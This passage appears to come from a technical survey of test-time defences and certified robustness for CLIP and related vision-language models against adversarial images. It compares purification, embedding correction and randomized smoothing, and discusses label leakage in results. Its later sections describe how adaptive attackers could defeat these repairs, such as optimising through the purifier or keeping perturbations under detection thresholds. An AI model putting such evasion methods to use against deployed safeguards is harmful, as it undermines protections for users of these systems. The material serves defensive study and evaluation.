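| VAE, one version | 43% | 22% | 0% |
| VAE, ten versions and a vote | 46% | 43% | 0% |

All four defences stopped the model from giving the attacker's label, but they differed in how often they recovered the correct one. A single VAE version of the image did slightly worse than JPEG compression, which means that much of the final result comes from voting over several versions. Comparing this with a vote over ten randomly shifted copies, without the VAE, would show how much the VAE itself contributes.

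The VAE added about 0.3 seconds per image, under 2% of the 18 seconds the whole process took. The same delay would considerably slow an image search engine that encodes a picture in a few milliseconds.

### Pushing the image away from its embedding

Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, noticed that weak random noise moves the embedding of an attacked image less than that of an ordinary photograph. Only stronger noise moves it more. Their defence, test-time counterattack (TTC), is based on this difference:

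1. Add random noise of up to 4/255 and measure how far the embedding moves, as a fraction of its length.
2. If the fraction is at least 0.2, treat the image as ordinary and classify the noisy copy.
3. Otherwise, use two steps of projected gradient descent to find a change of up to 4/255 that moves the embedding as far as possible from its starting point. Classify a weighted average of the noisy and changed copies.

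The search matters, because TTC raised average accuracy under attack from 2.7% to 39.2%, while random noise of the same strength raised it only to 3.9%. But TTC only moves the embedding away from its current position, without any target. It also lowered accuracy on clean ImageNet images from 59.7% to 49.4%.

TTC can be combined with a robust encoder. With an encoder trained by FARE, it raised average robust accuracy from 20.0% to 33.9%.

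### Filtering by spatial frequency

*Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (CSR; Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the search a target. It uses spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness changes across an image. Broad shapes have low frequencies, and fine texture has high ones. The researchers removed the middle and high frequencies from 1,000 ImageNet photographs. This changed the embeddings of ordinary photographs little, even with random noise added, but sharply changed those of attacked photographs.

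CSR first compares the embedding of the image with that of a blurred copy. If their cosine similarity is at least 0.85, it leaves the image alone. Otherwise, it makes three search steps for a change δ, of up to 4/255 per colour value, that maximises

cos(f(x + δ), f(x_blurred)) − λ · cos(f(x + δ), f(x))

where f is the image encoder and λ sets the weight of the second term. The first term pulls the embedding towards that of the blurred copy, and the second pushes it away from the attacked one. CSR keeps the best result of the three steps.

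Blurring alone also removes detail that CLIP needs. In the same comparison, blurring gave 56.7% clean and 34.5% robust accuracy, while CSR gave 62.9% and 58.1%.

The method also helped LLaVA against perturbations of 16/255. The score for captions rose from 21.3% to 64.3% of its level on unaltered images.

CSR fails when the attack does not depend on fine detail. When Nie and colleagues tested it against an attack that changes the colours of the whole picture, its accuracy was 3.7%, barely above the 2.2% of undefended CLIP. CSR did much better against a small adversarial patch in one corner, with 57.3% accuracy.

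### Correcting the embedding directly

Adaptive Geodesic Correction (AGC) changes the embedding instead of the image. A geodesic is the shortest path between two points on a sphere, and AGC moves the embedding along such a path. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *AGC*, describe these steps:

1. Make 32 copies of the image with random changes of perspective, as if someone had photographed it from slightly different angles. Average their embeddings to get an anchor.
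2. Measure d, the average cosine distance between the original embedding and the copies, and r, how similar the copies are to each other on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. Rotate the original embedding towards the anchor by β times the angle between them, where

β = 0.45 + 1.8 · d^0.9 · r

In an invented example, an ordinary photograph has d = 0.05 and r = 0.95, which gives β ≈ 0.57, so its embedding moves a little over halfway to the anchor. An attacked photograph with d = 0.6 and r = 0.9 has β ≈ 1.47, so its embedding moves well past the anchor.

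ReACT-CLIP, which Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026) present in *ReACT-CLIP*, also moves the embedding past an average of altered copies, but makes the copies with random noise. It first adds weak noise and then stronger noise to the image, and measures how far each moves the embedding:

drift = (move under stronger noise − move under weak noise) / move under weak noise

A larger drift suggests a stronger attack, so ReACT-CLIP then adds more noise to the ten copies used for the average. It adds the drift to a measure of how much the label probabilities change when it slightly distorts the image, and corrects the embedding only if the sum is at least 0.7.

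The developers of these methods report the following averages. They used different test sets and versions of CLIP, so the rows are not directly comparable.

| Defence | Test sets | Attack steps, budget | Clean accuracy: CLIP, defended | Robust accuracy: CLIP, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 16 | 10, 1/255 | 61.5%, 59.8% | 2.7%, 39.2% |
| TTC | 16 | 10, 4/255 | 61.5%, 56.0% | 0.1%, 20.6% |
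| CSR | 16 | 10, 1/255 | 63.6%, 62.9% | 1.0%, 58.1% |
| AGC | 8 | 100, 4/255 | 57.4%, 56.7% | 0.0%, 82.9% |
| ReACT-CLIP | 12 | 10, 4/255 | 66.5%, 65.4% | 0.1%, 61.0% |

On one graphics card, CLIP alone took 3.4 milliseconds per image and TTC took 33 to 35. CSR took 4.2 milliseconds for an ordinary image and 26.2 for an attacked one. On different hardware, AGC took 9.1 milliseconds, compared with 5.7 for CLIP. ReACT-CLIP runs the image encoder 14 times per image but doesn't calculate gradients.

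### Accuracy that rises under attack

AGC's robust accuracy is higher than its clean accuracy, although an attack should not make a classifier more accurate. The defended model correctly labelled 30.0% of unaltered satellite images and 93.4% of attacked ones.

Malik and colleagues explain how such results can arise through an effect they call label leakage. The attack uses the correct label to calculate which way to push the image, even if CLIP had already misclassified it. A defence that pushes the image back past its starting point can then make CLIP classify it correctly for the first time. This counts as a successful defence in the test, although a real attacker would have no reason to alter an image that CLIP already misclassifies.

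They demonstrated this with AOM and Defend-CLIP, two earlier defences that use noisy copies. CLIP misclassifies about a third of the more than 140,000 images in their 12 test sets. The correction fixed almost none of these errors when applied to the images without an attack, but fixed up to about two thirds when the researchers attacked the images first. With a strong correction, measured robust accuracy reached 85.3%, well above CLIP's 66.5% accuracy on unaltered images. At Defend-CLIP's published settings, the inflation was smaller, at 0.5 to 4.5 percentage points.

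Malik and colleagues did not test AGC this way, but leakage probably explains much of its 82.9%. CSR shows milder signs of leakage. On aircraft photographs, for example, its accuracy was 22.7% without an attack and 31.2% with one. Nie and colleagues also suggest that attacked images contain information about the correct direction.

ReACT-CLIP's own results avoid leakage because the researchers attacked only images that CLIP had classified correctly, but they overstate its worst-case robustness. Accuracy was 58.5% at a budget of 1/255 and 61.0% at 4/255, but an attacker with the larger budget could use the smaller perturbation. The larger attacks are probably easier to undo because they are easier to detect. ReACT-CLIP detected 93.2% of attacked images at 1/255 and 99.8% at 4/255.

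### Attacks that go through the repair

Purification defences for ordinary image classifiers have lost much of their apparent robustness under adaptive attacks, which search for an image that still fools the classifier after purification.

DiffPure (2022) adds noise to an image and uses a diffusion model to remove it over dozens of steps. An attack that uses gradients has to calculate how each pixel affects the answer through all those steps, which takes a lot of memory. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) reports that most developers of such defences had instead relied on an attack that does not use the defence's gradients. DiffPure's developers did calculate the gradients, and measured a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. The better attack in *DiffAttack* (2023) cut this to 46.88%.

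Later researchers still found the tests of DiffPure too weak. The attack in *ADBM* (2024) saves memory by recalculating intermediate results as needed, and averages over many random draws of the noise.

The tests of the CLIP repairs have been much easier. Xing and colleagues, like Malik and colleagues, gave the attacker CLIP's weights but no knowledge of the defence. The main experiments on CSR and AGC also use standard attacks on CLIP that do not take the repair into account. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks can get around test-time defences.

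An attacker could also try to evade some of these repairs by searching for perturbations that don't trigger them. CSR leaves an image unchanged if blurring barely changes its embedding, and ReACT-CLIP does so if its score stays below 0.7. Meeting these conditions might require a larger or less effective perturbation, but only an experiment can show how much protection would remain.

Akbarian and colleagues let an attacker optimise through their VAE. Without the VAE, the attack generally raised the cosine score with the target text to 0.8 in fewer than 1,000 steps. With it, most scores were still below 0.19 after 3,000 steps. This is encouraging, but the researchers say that the VAE disrupts the attacker's gradients, and DiffPure shows that calculating gradients better can undo such an advantage. Elsewhere, Akbarian and colleagues say that the attacker in their setting can't optimise through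 the purifier. A stronger test would average over many of the VAE's random versions and try several step sizes.

Researchers have re-tested the CLIP defences with stronger attacks, but not adaptive ones. In the comparison by Nie and colleagues, TTC's accuracy fell to 0.6% or less in every group of test sets under AutoAttack at 4/255. Malik and colleagues compared seven other test-time defences with ReACT-CLIP, again using attacks built on undefended CLIP. Closed-loop prompting, which also relies on random copies, lost much of its robustness under an adaptive attack, so the figures for the other repairs are best treated as upper estimates of their robustness.

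In *Backdoor as Probe*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) edit one layer of CLIP so that attacked images produce a strong internal signal, then repair only those images. This raised average robust accuracy on 16 test sets from 1.0% to 52.3% at a perturbation budget of 1/255. An attacker who knew the edited weights could try to keep the signal weak.

### A radius within which the label cannot change

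Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee that holds however clever the attacker is. It classifies many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and returns the most common label. The guarantee applies to this vote, not to a single run of the model.

Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and at least a share p of all possible noisy copies get the label "dog", where p is above one half. Changing the original image by a total Euclidean distance R shifts the centre of the noise. In the worst case, this lowers the share for "dog" to

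Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The share stays above one half, so the majority label can't change, as long as

R < σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

For example, if pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25 and p is 99%, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. Changing each of an image's 150,528 colour values by just 1/255 produces a perturbation of length 1.52, so the guarantee does not cover even the weakest attacks in the tests above.

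More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but also makes the image harder to recognise. More copies also help, because p has to be estimated from them. If 1,000 copies all agree, p is at least 99.3% with 99.9% statistical confidence, which gives a radius of 0.62. If 100,000 all agree, the radius is 0.95, so a hundred times as much computation extends the radius by only about half.

CLIP adds a difficulty because each new list of labels creates a new classifier. *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* (2023) reuses guarantees from similar prompts to certify new ones quickly, and tests this with several models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The method bounds how often the old and new classifiers disagree. If the old classifier labels at least 99% of an image's noisy copies "dog", and the new prompt changes the label of at most 1% of them, then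 the new classifier labels at least 98% of them "dog". With σ at 0.25, the certified radius shrinks only from 0.58 to 0.51.

A generative model's written answers have no obvious majority. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, therefore sort the answers into classes, such as harmful and harmless, or commands a robot could carry out. The guarantee requires a limit on how often the sorting is wrong. They also show that 100 to 1,000 times fewer noisy copies can be enough with little loss, which matters because each copy requires a full run of a large model.

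### Guarantees for images far from every photograph

A guarantee that holds within a radius around a photograph does not cover a fooling image built from random static. With pixel values from 0 to 1, random static is typically at least 112 units from any 224-by-224-pixel photograph, almost 200 times the radius of 0.58 in the example.

Smoothing can certify a fooling image. If nearly all noisy copies of the image get the label "Mona Lisa", the method guarantees that small changes to the image won't alter that label, even though the label is wrong. The added noise might break existing fooling images, but an attacker could build new ones that withstand it.

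A different kind of certificate puts an upper limit on confidence. One way to obtain it is to replace each pixel value with a range and calculate the resulting ranges through every layer. For example, if a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, then 2a − b lies between 0.5 and 1.1. The final ranges limit the network's confidence for all images within a chosen distance of an unfamiliar one. The ranges tend to widen at each layer, so for a model as deep as CLIP the limit would probably be too loose to be useful without special training.

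Another way is to combine the classifier with a simple model of how common an input is among familiar images. Let ρ(x) be the probability density of input x under a model of familiar images, divided by its density under a model of unfamiliar ones. With K labels and equal weight on the two models, the combined confidence in label k is

[ρ(x) · c_k(x) + 1/K] / [ρ(x) + 1]

where c_k(x) is the classifier's own confidence. Since c_k(x) cannot exceed 1, the result is at most (ρ + 1/K) / (ρ + 1). With ten labels and ρ = 0.01, the limit is 10.9%, even if the classifier is completely certain. With ρ = 100, it is 99.1%, so the classifier can still be confident about familiar images.

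If ρ falls towards zero far from the training data, this gives the guarantee that ordinary ReLU networks lack. However, it is hard to find a density model that gives new photographs a high ρ and strange images a low one. Pixel distances work poorly for this, as they do for radial-basis networks. Distances between CLIP embeddings are more meaningful, but then the guarantee covers embeddings rather than images, and an attacker may be able to give a strange image an ordinary embedding.

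Both certificates limit only softmax confidence, so neither would stop a master image from ranking first in an image search.
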